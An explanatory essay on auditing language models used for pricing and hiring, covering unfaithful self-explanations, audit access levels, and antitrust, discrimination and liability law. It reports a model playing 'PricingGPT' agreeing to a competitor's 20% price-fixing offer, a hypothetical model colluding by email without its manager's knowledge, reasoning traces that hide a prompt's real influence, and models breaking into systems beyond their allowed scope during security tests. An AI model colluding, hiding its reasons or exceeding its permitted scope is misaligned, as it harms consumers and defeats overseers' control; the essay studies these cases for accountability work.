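# Auditing large language models for conduct and intent when the models cannot explain their own outputs

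## The problem and the concepts it needs

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies use them to answer customers, sort job applications, approve credit and set prices, and these uses sometimes lead to complaints, investigations or lawsuits. Someone must then establish what the model did, what caused it, and whether any person or firm intended it. A model's account of its own output is fluent but often fails to match what produced that output, so an auditor needs other ways to find out.

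Suppose two online shops, Alder and Birch, sell the same bicycle light, and each uses a language model to set its prices. Every night a script sends Alder's model a page of text containing the day's sales, the wholesale cost, Birch's current price, and the owner's standing instruction to maximise long-run profit. The model returns a price. Birch does much the same, perhaps with the same model from the same provider. Both shops charge £20 for the light in January and £26 by June, although the wholesale cost has not changed. A competition authority opens an investigation, and an investigator asks why the prices rose.

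Several explanations fit these prices. Demand may have risen. Each model may have been responding to a price history in which the rival matched every cut a day later, so that cutting gained nothing. Prices can then stay high without any communication or agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. Birch's owner may have telephoned Alder's. Or one owner may have added a line to the instructions about avoiding price wars, whether or not they considered how a model would act on it. Competition law treats these cases very differently, depending largely on whether the firms reached an agreement, and an auditor cannot tell from the prices alone which one occurred.

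Suppose the investigator asks Alder's model the question and gets back a tidy paragraph about strong seasonal demand. The paragraph's value as evidence depends on how the model produced it.

### From text to numbers and back

A language model takes in text, called the context, and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In an illustrative example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then uses a random number to pick a token according to these probabilities. If it picks "all", that word is added to the context, the model runs again on the longer text, and "the" now gets 0.77. This repeats until the text is complete. The model generates a price such as "26" in the same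 way.

Between the text and the probabilities lies a great deal of arithmetic. The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, set out what happens next in the transformer, the design on which today's large models mostly rest. Multiplying a token's vector by three learned tables of numbers gives three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens in the context, turns the resulting scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions to make the token's new vector. In symbols,

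Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of a query, softmax is the function that turns scores into proportions, and Z holds the new vectors. This operation, attention, is how the figure for Birch's price can come to affect the vector that yields Alder's. A model repeats it through many layers, with other arithmetic in between.

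The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations, which change with every text. The weights are the numbers that training has fixed, and they stay the same from one night to the next. Llama 3.1 405B, which Jurafsky and Martin mention, has 405 billion of them. If Alder's model has, in effect, a policy of following Birch upwards, that policy consists in how billions of multiplications come out when the model is given a certain kind of text, and no line of code contains it.

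The random draw matters too. Slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture describe a setting called temperature, which controls how widely the draw ranges. The software divides each token's score s(w) by the temperature T before turning scores into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T)

A low temperature favours the most likely tokens. If the four words in the example were the whole vocabulary, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 would raise the probability of "all" from 0.44 to about 0.58. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it involves no random draw. When tokens are drawn at random, the same prompt may give £26 on one run and £25 on the next, so a rerun that returns £25 does not show that a log recording £26 is wrong. Part of the reason for a particular price may also be a random number. The draw happens outside the network, so inspecting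 the weights cannot recover it.

### Why an explanation is one more output

A self-explanation is a model's answer when someone asks why it gave an earlier output. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) observes that generating this explanation is "simply another execution of the language model". The model again predicts and samples tokens, but its context now includes the price and the question. Tokens become likely because they suit that context. People who explain a price rise usually mention demand and costs, so we should expect the model to mention them too, whatever caused the rise.

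Asking for the price and the reasons in a single prompt does not solve this problem. Sarkar grants that asking for reasons may change the answer, possibly for the better, but the explanation is still not grounded in the mechanism that produced the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that asking for an explanation may alter the decision that needs explaining.

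Sarkar also makes a stronger claim, that if the model has no access to information about its own processing, then E could not reflect that processing even in theory. But when the explanation follows in the same conversation, attention lets its tokens draw on vectors that also fed into the price, so some of the relevant information is available. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe their own internals and credit part of the success to such privileged access. It is hard to see why an ordinary pricing model, without that special training, would use the information in the same way when someone types "why?". Investigators often have even less to work with, because typing an old price into a new conversation, perhaps with a newer version of the model, starts a computation that has no connection with the one that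 set the price.

A model can correctly justify an answer without revealing what caused it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that critics confuse explaining an answer with tracing the activations behind it. It points out that people cannot see their own mechanism either. They justify an answer by appeal to the subject matter, and a model's justification can be correct in the same sense. This seems right if the question is whether £26 is a sensible price for a bicycle light, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on where it came from. But the investigator needs to know what led to £26 on a particular night in June, and even an excellent justification for a price is compatible with almost any cause.

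### Traces, computations and faithfulness

Many models write out their working before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Herrewijnen and colleagues count it as a kind of self-explanation, but an investigator has good reason to separate it from explanations the model gives after answering. The trace's tokens are in the context when the model produces its answer, so they can influence that answer, while a later explanation cannot.

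Still, the trace is text, and it can differ from the computation in the activations that produced the price. Barez, Wu and colleagues illustrate this in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* with a triangle whose sides measure 5, 12 and 13 centimetres. The prompt contains a false hint that the sides add up to 32. The model may work through the problem step by step, copy 32 as the total, and never mention the hint. Alder's trace could likewise go through sales and costs and arrive at £26 when the main influence on the result was Birch's price.

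Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names the factors that caused the output, and plausible if it convinces people. The distinction in this form owes much to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, who give the example of a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with the program's explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the real basis of the forecast, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome, because nothing about it would prompt the judge to question it. They add that people cannot assess faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Because every explanation simplifies, they suggest asking whether it is faithful enough for its intended use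 on a given kind of input.

Barez and colleagues define faithfulness in more detail. Each step in a faithful trace must be causally relevant, so a step fails the test if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. The trace must also be complete, meaning that it discloses all the relevant causes, though it need not map one-to-one onto the internal computation. They also require sound reasoning, and they include accordance with legal constraints among the standards of soundness. For an auditor, requiring soundness is a mistake. A trace that accurately records an unlawful reason for raising a price is what the investigator hopes to find, and it would be odd to call it unfaithful because the reason was bad. Herrewijnen and colleagues use the term better here, since they allow that a wrong answer can come with a faithful explanation.

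Neither definition provides a direct measurement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary by task or model.

### What an auditor can reach

What an investigator can find out depends heavily on what they can access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an AI financial adviser that begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm that deployed the assistant has the logs, the prompts and the records of what it did. The company that built the model can check whether someone tampered with its training data. An outside regulator sees only the harmful advice and must infer the cause from behaviour,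 with much lower confidence.

With Alder's logs alone, the investigator can build a timeline of which instructions were in force, whether Birch's price appeared in the prompt, and what price the model returned and when. The logs cannot show what the model would have done with a different prompt. If the investigator can also query the model, they can run a black-box audit, which uses only inputs and outputs. They can delete Birch's price from the prompt, run it many times and check whether the model still returns £26. This test requires the same model that set the price, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that providers sometimes update models without announcing it.

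Reasoning traces, where they exist, also record what the model wrote before its answer. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) describes them as a kind of evidence with no counterpart in older software. It also notes that during 2025 providers moved towards encrypting the full trace and releasing only a model-written summary. An investigator who receives "the reasoning" should first find out whether it is the full trace or a summary.

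In a white-box audit, the auditor can also read or alter the model's weights and activations. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes activations as a model's "intermediate computations", and only white-box access reaches them. Operators seldom store activations, but someone with the original weights and the exact original prompt can recompute them to a close approximation. Interpreting the activations is a separate problem and harder than recomputing them.

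Access labels such as "grey-box" have no agreed meaning in this field. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and other deployment records, without the model's internals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use it for a partial view of the internals, and their black-box access sometimes includes reasoning traces. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts traces under grey-box access and puts logs, training data and source code under a separate heading, "outside-the-box". An expert witness who writes only "grey-box access" therefore tells the court very little, and it is better to list the items the access covered.

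In January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that outside evaluators were often limited to black-box queries, at the developer's discretion, and rarely if ever received reasoning traces or model internals. Those arrangements were mostly voluntary, so an authority that can compel disclosure may get more access.

### Conduct, cause and intent

Investigators of AI systems face at least three questions, which *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) lists separately: what the system did, what caused it to do so, and what the user intended. Gruber and Hilgert use a similar order in their procedure. The examiner first compiles a record of what the system did and when, leaving the reasons aside. Attribution comes next, and they regard it as interpretation because it adds no new evidence. The examiner then classifies each action as one that the user directly instructed, one that the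 system derived from an ambiguous instruction, one that it started on its own, or one whose origin cannot be determined.

Answering one of the three questions does not settle the next. Suppose the logs show that Alder's model set a price of £26, and in repeated queries the price falls to £22 whenever Birch's price is missing from the prompt. This is good evidence that Birch's price caused the higher price, but Alder's owner may never have thought about Birch. Now suppose instead that Alder's owner emailed Birch's owner to propose that both hold their prices at £26, but never changed the model's instructions, and the model would have set £26 anyway. The owner clearly intended to coordinate prices, but that intent had no effect on what the model did.

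The middle question is still important. Staeves and colleagues argue that an investigator can attribute a system's malicious act to a person only by linking the action to its cause, and that this link becomes harder to draw as systems act more autonomously and their outputs no longer follow from any single instruction. They are more hopeful about investigating users, because established forensic techniques work on chat histories, files and logs. They think that working out what a developer meant a model to do needs techniques that do not yet exist. Developers train models largely by trying different configurations and keeping the one that works best, so a given training choice is not reliable evidence of a purpose. An investigator will rarely be able to tell from a model's behaviour alone whether someone built in a tendency to follow a rival's price or whether it emerged by accident.

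Much of the evidence about what Alder's owner wanted will therefore be outside the model, in emails, contracts and the wording of the instructions. How much of this evidence the investigator needs depends on the legal rule. Some rules require a purpose, some require only knowledge, and some require no particular state of mind.

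## Deciding what has to be proved

If Alder and Birch sold their bicycle lights to American customers, a case against them would probably rest on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 statute against contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts read all three terms as requiring an agreement. The restraint must also be unreasonable, which judges usually decide under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against any benefits. But a plain agreement between competitors on price is illegal per se, meaning that judges don't do this weighing, so it would not help Alder to show that £26 is a fair price for a bicycle light. The case would depend almost entirely on whether the shops agreed.

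### Agreement and tacit collusion

An agreement doesn't require a signature or even a promise. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) retells *United States v. Foley*, in which an estate agent hosted a private dinner for competitors in the Washington area and announced that he would raise his commission from 6% to 7%, whatever they did. Several of them followed, and the courts found a conspiracy. Judges look for a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", phrases that recur in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a ruling by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. Circumstantial evidence is enough, because outsiders seldom obtain direct evidence.

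Firms can also arrive at high prices without an agreement. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the US Supreme Court described how firms in a concentrated market may recognise their shared interests and price like a monopolist, a process it called "not in itself unlawful". Sethi gives two reasons for tolerating this. First, parallel prices are ambiguous evidence, since a rise in costs or demand also produces them. Second, a court has no sensible order to make, because it would have to set prices itself or tell a shop to ignore its competitor's posted prices.

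An investigator who proves that Alder's model learned to follow Birch upwards, and that Birch's learned to follow Alder, hasn't established a violation. Alder's lawyers might offer the same proof in its defence.

Plaintiffs therefore need "plus factors", which are evidence beyond the parallel prices themselves. The Third Circuit lists three kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances. It adds that in a market with few sellers, the first two may only describe tacit collusion in other words. If an expert shows that Alder passed up a profitable one-night price cut, for example, that would be expected under both conspiracy and tacit collusion. Messages between the shops, private data passing from one to the other, or an abrupt change in how they set prices would be better evidence of which one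 occurred.

Criminal prosecution adds a modest requirement of intent. Asil and Wollmann, in *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under U.S. Antitrust Laws?* (2023), trace the standard to *United States v. U.S. Gypsum* (1978), where the Supreme Court required knowledge of an action's probable consequences, which is more than carelessness but less than a desire to cause them. For direct price fixing, the prosecution must show that the defendants knew there was an agreement and that its purpose was to fix prices. This is general intent, which means that the defendants meant to do the act, whether or not they knew it was a crime. A civil plaintiff does not have to prove intent separately, but nobody can consciously commit to a scheme without some awareness of it, so proving the agreement also proves part of the mental element.

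### The pricing-software cases

The leading American cases concern software that recommends rents and hotel rates. In most of them, the central issue is a structure called hub and spoke, in which each competitor (a spoke) has a contract with the same supplier (the hub). Those contracts alone are ordinary commerce. A price-fixing conspiracy also requires a rim, which is an agreement among the competitors themselves.

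In December 2024, Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, ruled in *Duffy v. Yardi Systems* that renters suing landlords who used Yardi's pricing software had plausibly alleged an agreement among those landlords. They claimed that the landlords knowingly fed confidential data into a system that set prices for all of them. Lasnik let the claim proceed as per se price fixing, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) called a departure from all earlier decisions on algorithmic collusion.

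Hotel guests in Las Vegas had less success in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, where they sued over software called GuestRev. Sethi describes the software as combining a hotel's own private data with its competitors' public prices. The district court saw nothing unreasonable in consulting public sources and dismissed the case. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, affirmed in August 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026.

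A New Jersey judge dismissed *Cornish-Adebiyi*, a similar suit against Atlantic City casino-hotels and Cendyn, because the alleged conspiracy lacked a rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed. The guests alleged that each hotel continuously sent unpublished prices and occupancy figures to Cendyn's platform, knowing that its competitors did the same, and that the platform used all of this data to recommend rates. The hotels accepted the recommendations 90% of the time. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Casino-hotels have an added reason to fill their rooms because guests gamble, and the judges thought it significant that none cut prices to do so. A Cendyn executive had also urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

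The court rejected two of the hotels' defences for reasons that matter to an audit. The hotels kept the final say over prices, but the court replied that competitors who agree on prices are fixing them, even if they sometimes deviate. Routine deviation might have defeated the claim, so it is worth measuring how often users override the software's prices. The hotels had also adopted the software at different times over fourteen years. The court replied that the alleged conspiracy concerned how they used it from 2018, and that software that learns from data may become capable of coordinating prices long after a firm installs it.

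All of this concerned a complaint, so the court had to accept the guests' allegations as true. The guests still have to prove them. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a further appeal.

The ruling's conflict with the Ninth Circuit is narrower than the break that Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) presents. By the time *Gibson* reached the appeals court, the guests had dropped their claim of an agreement among the hotels and argued only that the software licences restrained trade. The allegations about data also differed between the cases. Holland & Knight (2026) sees a consensus emerging on this point, with claims tending to survive when plaintiffs allege that the software pooled competitors' non-public information and to fail otherwise.

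Whether software pools data is a technical question that someone can check. In *Mach v. Yardi*, a California case, the parties agreed to begin with how the software collected and used customers' prices. Yardi produced evidence on this, and in October 2025 the court granted it summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case without a trial. Inside Class Actions, a legal blog, called it the first such ruling on algorithmic price fixing. Yardi (2025) says the court confirmed that the software by design cannot use a client's confidential pricing data to recommend prices. In the Seattle case, however, the judge largely refused Yardi's request for summary judgment in October 2026 and allowed renters to seek evidence from landlords, according to Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*.

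The best-known case, against the rent-software company RealPage, has led to settlements but no verdict on how the software worked. A November 2025 consent judgment limits RealPage to rental data at least twelve months old and requires a monitor. A year later a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million to renters, as Strupp reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026).

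Sethi thinks the focus on private data is a mistake. Drawing on work by the economist Joseph Harrington, the article describes a vendor that recommends a small price increase to all its clients at once, watches each client's own sales, and repeats this until profits stop rising. The vendor never uses one client's data to advise another, yet every client ends up near the monopoly price. Software that does pool data may only be forecasting demand better. Sethi would look at whether the software maximises one client's profit or everyone's. The economic argument is persuasive, but a plaintiff in court today still needs to focus first on the use of private data.

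For Alder and Birch, an investigator should find out whether anything private to Birch, such as its costs, stock or planned prices, reached Alder's model. Even if both shops use the same provider, a model with fixed weights carries nothing from one shop's queries to the other's unless someone has built a shared database or memory around it, or the provider trains later versions on customers' text.

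### Whose intent counts

The third possibility, training on customers' text, worries the US Justice Department. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech of May 2026, Glad, who runs the department's criminal antitrust enforcement, argues that a language model could become a hub if it trains on competitors' confidential inputs and the competitors know this. Glad adds that most providers train on user inputs by default. That claim is too broad for pricing systems, because the large providers' terms for business customers have generally promised not to do so. An auditor should read the terms that applied on the relevant dates. Glad also cites the New Jersey dismissal, which the appeals court overturned two months later, but the speech's main point still holds that these cases depend on the rim, the agreement among the competitors themselves.

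Glad judges intent mainly by "the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". The test is whether the person knowingly used the system to do what they could not lawfully do themselves, regardless of who wrote the code or whether a manager used an employee or an autonomous agent to carry out a scheme. Under this test, neither legal advice nor following the model is a defence. An investigator who adopts this view will spend less time on the model's activations and more on who chose the pricing tool, what they understood about its data, and what they did after prices rose.

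Glad's approach works well when a person knew, but it is less clear what happens when nobody did. Asil and Wollmann imagine a manager who hands pricing to a language model with an email account. The model writes to the manager of a competing firm and offers to match a 20% price rise, and the competitor accepts. The model's own manager may never find out. Asil and Wollmann argue that the model itself can meet the requirements of both agreement and intent, and that its firm should be liable under *respondeat superior*, the doctrine that holds employers responsible for what employees do at work.

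Their case for agreement is the stronger half of their argument. Courts judge assent by what the parties say and do, and the model's email would look like assent to anyone reading it. Refusing to recognise the agreement would also reward firms for delegating collusion to software. To show that a model could behave this way, Asil and Wollmann told ChatGPT in July 2023 to act as a profit-maximising "PricingGPT". When they posed as a competitor and proposed that both raise prices by 20%, it accepted, although the same prompt sometimes produced a refusal. They also cite American e-commerce law, under which two computers can form a binding contract that no human has reviewed. This analogy supports them less than they suggest, because the drafters of that law describe the software as a tool and find the intention in how people program and use it, which is much closer to Glad's position.

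The argument about intent has a bigger problem because it relies on the model's own account of what it knows. To show that the model knows the consequences of collusion, Asil and Wollmann asked ChatGPT, which answered that prices rise and consumers lose. As with any self-explanation, a correct answer does not establish that the model used this knowledge when it accepted the offer. Asil and Wollmann also point out that an appeals court upheld a company's conviction under Section 1 in *United States v. Hilton Hotels*, although no employee was convicted. But in that case, a human purchasing agent had committed the acts.

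Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), treat AI programs as agents that can cause harm but have no intentions, and would hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards. A court can then presume that the program intended the foreseeable results of its actions, or ask whether its conduct met a standard of care, without having to establish its mental state. A company should not owe a lower duty of care because it replaced a human agent with software. This approach suits defamation or bad advice, where the law already has standards of reasonable conduct. It fits price fixing less well, because high prices are also the foreseeable result of tacit collusion, so presuming that Alder's model intended them does not prove an agreement.

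Sethi argues that much of what lawyers call algorithmic tacit collusion already counts as an agreement. The law excuses tacit collusion between people because courts can neither prove it reliably nor remedy it sensibly, but Sethi argues that they can do both with an algorithm. Experts can inspect the code for a rule that rewards high prices and punishes low ones, or run the software in a simulated market to see whether it learns one. If competitors share a vendor, experts can measure whether prices rise as more of them subscribe. A judge can then order the firm to remove the collusive feature and leave public prices alone. Intent is neither necessary nor sufficient under this approach, and antitrust courts often treat motive the same way.

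No court has adopted this theory, and its assumptions fit language models poorly. Sethi writes that one can read an algorithm's "mind" because it follows computational rules. An expert can do that with a ten-line program whose rule is that Alder never undercuts Birch, but not with the weights of a language model. The remedy is also harder to apply than it seems, because a model's ability to anticipate a competitor's reaction is part of its general competence and also helps it compete. Testing in a simulated market is least affected by these objections, because it requires access only to the model's behaviour, not to its rule.

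The four positions give different results for the emailing model if its manager knew nothing. Asil and Wollmann would hold the firm criminally liable. Glad's test, read strictly, would require a prosecutor to find a human who knew, although the speech cites Asil and Wollmann's article and avoids announcing a charging theory. Ayres and Balkin would hold the firm responsible by an objective standard, without attributing a mind to the software. Sethi would hold the firm responsible even without the email, provided that the model's strategy was collusive. Until a court chooses among these positions, an auditor should record separately what the software did and what each person knew, because they depend on different parts of that record.

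### A formal definition of intention

Computer scientists have tried to say precisely what it would mean for an algorithm to intend something. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from an agent with beliefs about how the world works and a utility for each way things might turn out. Their idea is that if you act in order to bring something about, you would lose your reason for acting if it were going to happen anyway. In simplified notation, an agent that chooses action a intends to affect an outcome O if

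EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′ with O held at the value a would give it)

where EU is expected utility by the agent's own beliefs and a′ ranges over the alternatives. If O were guaranteed, in other words, some other action would be at least as good. The full definition also requires O to belong to a smallest set of outcomes for which this is true, which keeps out irrelevant side effects. To intend a particular value of O, the agent must also regard it as the best of those that the action might produce.

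To apply this to the two shops, assume that the light costs £14 wholesale and that twenty customers a night buy from the cheaper shop, or split equally if the prices match. Birch charges £26 and matches any cut a day later. Alder's model, whose utility is Alder's profit, can hold Alder's price at £26 or cut it to £22 for the next thirty nights. Holding earns £12 on each of ten lights a night, or £3,600 in all. Cutting earns £160 on the first night, when Alder gets all twenty customers, and £80 on each of the other twenty-nine, or £2,480 in all, so the model holds the price at £26.

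If Birch were guaranteed to stay at £26 whatever Alder did, cutting would bring in all twenty customers every night and earn £4,800, compared with £3,600 from holding. That removes the reason for holding, so by this definition the model held at £26 in order to affect Birch's price.

In another version, demand explains the price. Each shop has ten customers who never look at the other shop and will pay £26. Holding the price earns £3,600, cutting it earns £2,400, and guaranteeing Birch's price changes neither figure. The model still charges £26, but it does not intend to affect Birch's price.

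So the definition separates two explanations that the price history cannot. It also suggests an experiment, in which we tell the model that Birch has committed to £26 for a month and see whether the model cuts its own price. Ward and colleagues (2024) develop this kind of behavioural test in *The Reasons that Agents Act* and apply it to language models. The definition is hard to apply because it requires the agent's beliefs and utilities, and a language model comes with no list of either. We could take the utility from the owner's instruction to maximise long-run profit, but that makes an assumption about how the model processes the instruction, and a sceptical court could reject it.

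This formal sense of intent also raises a legal difficulty, because the model can have it without any agreement. *Brooke Group* permits what the model did when it held its price in order to keep Birch's price high.

The finding may be more useful under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition. Sethi explains that courts have interpreted it to cover a single firm's conduct that makes coordination easier, if there is evidence of anticompetitive intent. In September 2024 a claim against Amazon survived on this basis. The Commission alleges that an Amazon algorithm called Project Nessie raised prices where it predicted other shops would follow. A judge will still want to know what people at the company intended, which a test on the model cannot show.

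### Claims that need less proof of intent

Many claims over a model's output require no guilty mind, which makes some of them easier to bring. California changed its competition law with AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026. The statute covers a "common pricing algorithm", meaning any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence prices. The data need not be confidential, so Birch's public price could count, and two shops using the same model might fall within the definition. AB 325 prohibits using such a tool as part of a conspiracy, which adds little to the older rule. It also prohibits using or distributing one while coercing somebody to adopt the price it recommends, which is more novel. An auditor checking for coercion would look at penalties for overriding the software, like the scores that Cendyn allegedly gave its hotels. AB 325 also makes complaints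 under state antitrust law easier to plead, because plaintiffs must make a conspiracy plausible but need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

European Union law defines coordination more broadly. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits both agreements and concerted practices. Under the Court of Justice's 1972 *Dyestuffs* judgment, firms engage in a concerted practice when they knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition, even without an agreement. A firm may still adapt intelligently to what its competitors do, but it may not have direct or indirect contact with them that reduces uncertainty about their future conduct.

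In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent the agencies using it a message about a cap on discounts, and then built the cap into the system. The Court of Justice held that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves, for example by objecting or reporting it. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it. If a provider told Alder and Birch that its pricing model would stop undercutting competitors from Monday, the investigator would want the message, evidence that each owner opened it, and the prices before and after. The infringement does not require a harmful motive, and the European Commission can fine a firm that acted negligently. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm cannot escape liability on the grounds that an algorithm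 set the price. Article 101 probably does not cover two models that only react to each other's public prices, with no contact of any kind.

Discrimination law contains both kinds of claim. Suppose Alder's owner also uses a language model to screen job applications, and it rejects more women than men. Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, a claim of disparate treatment requires proof that the employer treated an applicant worse because of her sex. It doesn't require proof of hatred. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court held that an openly sex-based policy is discriminatory even if the employer means well. If the model's score drops when only the applicant's first name changes from John to Joan, sex probably influenced the result. The law is unsettled on whether that influence counts as disparate treatment by the employer when no person knew about it or chose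 it, for much the same reasons as in antitrust.

A claim of disparate impact avoids that difficulty. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. The applicant must identify a particular practice and show that it disadvantages a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. For the first step, federal guidelines from 1978 use a rule of thumb that a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. If Alder's model passes 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio is 0.6. An auditor can calculate this from the logs without explaining what happened inside the model, though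 the later steps need evidence about the job and other ways of screening. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue.

Negligence requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and damage that the failure caused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. Nobody had to find out why the chatbot gave that answer. In harder cases, the auditor would ask what testing the company did, whether it knew of similar errors, and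 whether an affordable check would have caught this one.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive requires no proof of intent or negligence. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defect. The directive entered into force in December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, so older systems generally stay under the previous rules.

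The directive's presumptions matter most when nobody can explain a model. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Under these rules, an unexplained output may hurt the manufacturer more than the claimant. But the directive covers only death, injury, property damage and data loss, so a customer who overpaid for a bicycle light or a rejected job applicant can't rely on it for that loss.

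The table sets each claim beside the kind of audit finding that would bear on it.

| Claim | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Audit finding that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1 (civil) | An agreement among competitors that unreasonably restrains trade | A competitor's private data reached the model; the firms or their agents exchanged messages; the firm rarely overrode the recommended price |
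| Sherman Act, Section 1 (criminal) | The same agreement, with general intent, beyond reasonable doubt | Records of who chose the tool or wrote its instructions, and what they knew about its data and effects |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | An unfair method of competition; for one firm's conduct, evidence of anticompetitive intent | The model holds its price only when doing so can influence a competitor, and company documents describe that aim |
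| California's AB 325 | A common pricing algorithm, used in a conspiracy or with coercion | Both firms use the tool; competitor data changes its output; users face penalties for overriding it |
| Article 101, concerted practice | Contact that reduces uncertainty between competitors, and conduct that follows from it | Each firm received and opened a message about pricing, did not object, and then changed its prices |
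| Disparate treatment | Worse treatment because of a protected trait | The output changes when only the trait changes; the instructions mention the trait or a stand-in for it |
| Disparate impact | A particular practice that disadvantages a group, without sufficient justification or despite a better alternative | Selection rates by group; another setting selects equally good candidates with a smaller gap |
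| Negligence | A duty, a lack of reasonable care, and damage resulting from it | The error recurs under ordinary use; the company skipped a test or ignored earlier reports |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect, damage of a covered kind, and a causal link, with presumptions that ease proof | A reproducible malfunction; a breached safety requirement; evidence that the manufacturer failed to disclose |

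## Securing the record of what the system did

Suppose the investigator picks the night of 14 June and asks how Alder's model came to return £26. The answer depends on the text the model received, the version that processed it, the settings for the random draw, and the people who arranged them. The model's provider, the company that hosts Alder's shop, and Alder itself may each hold part of the evidence. They may delete some of it within weeks, so the investigator should secure it before forming theories about the price.

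### The text the model received

The model's only source of information about that day's trading was its context, so an exact copy of the context is the most valuable record. The context usually begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software adds to every request. The wording may have changed since June, so the investigator also needs the edit history, with the date of each change and the account that made it. If someone added a line on 2 March about avoiding price wars and prices began to climb on 4 March, the investigator has a possible cause and a person to interview.

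The rest of the context changes from night to night. User inputs are whatever a person or script sends, such as the day's sales. Retrieved documents are texts that the software looks up and inserts, such as a market report or a page from Birch's website. The log should hold the text itself rather than a link, because a web page can change the next day. If Birch's private data reached Alder's model, an investigator would probably find it here.

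Many systems are agents, which means the model works in steps and makes tool calls. A tool call is a request for other software to do something, such as fetch Birch's price or change the price on Alder's website. An auditor needs both the request and the reply, because a request can fail. If the model requested a price change from £24 to £26 and the request failed, customers went on paying £24.

In a long task, the order of the text matters too. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Its researchers reran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when three turns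 of its own activity followed the reminder. A report that the model "was told to stay in scope" would be accurate in both cases but would omit where the reminder appeared.

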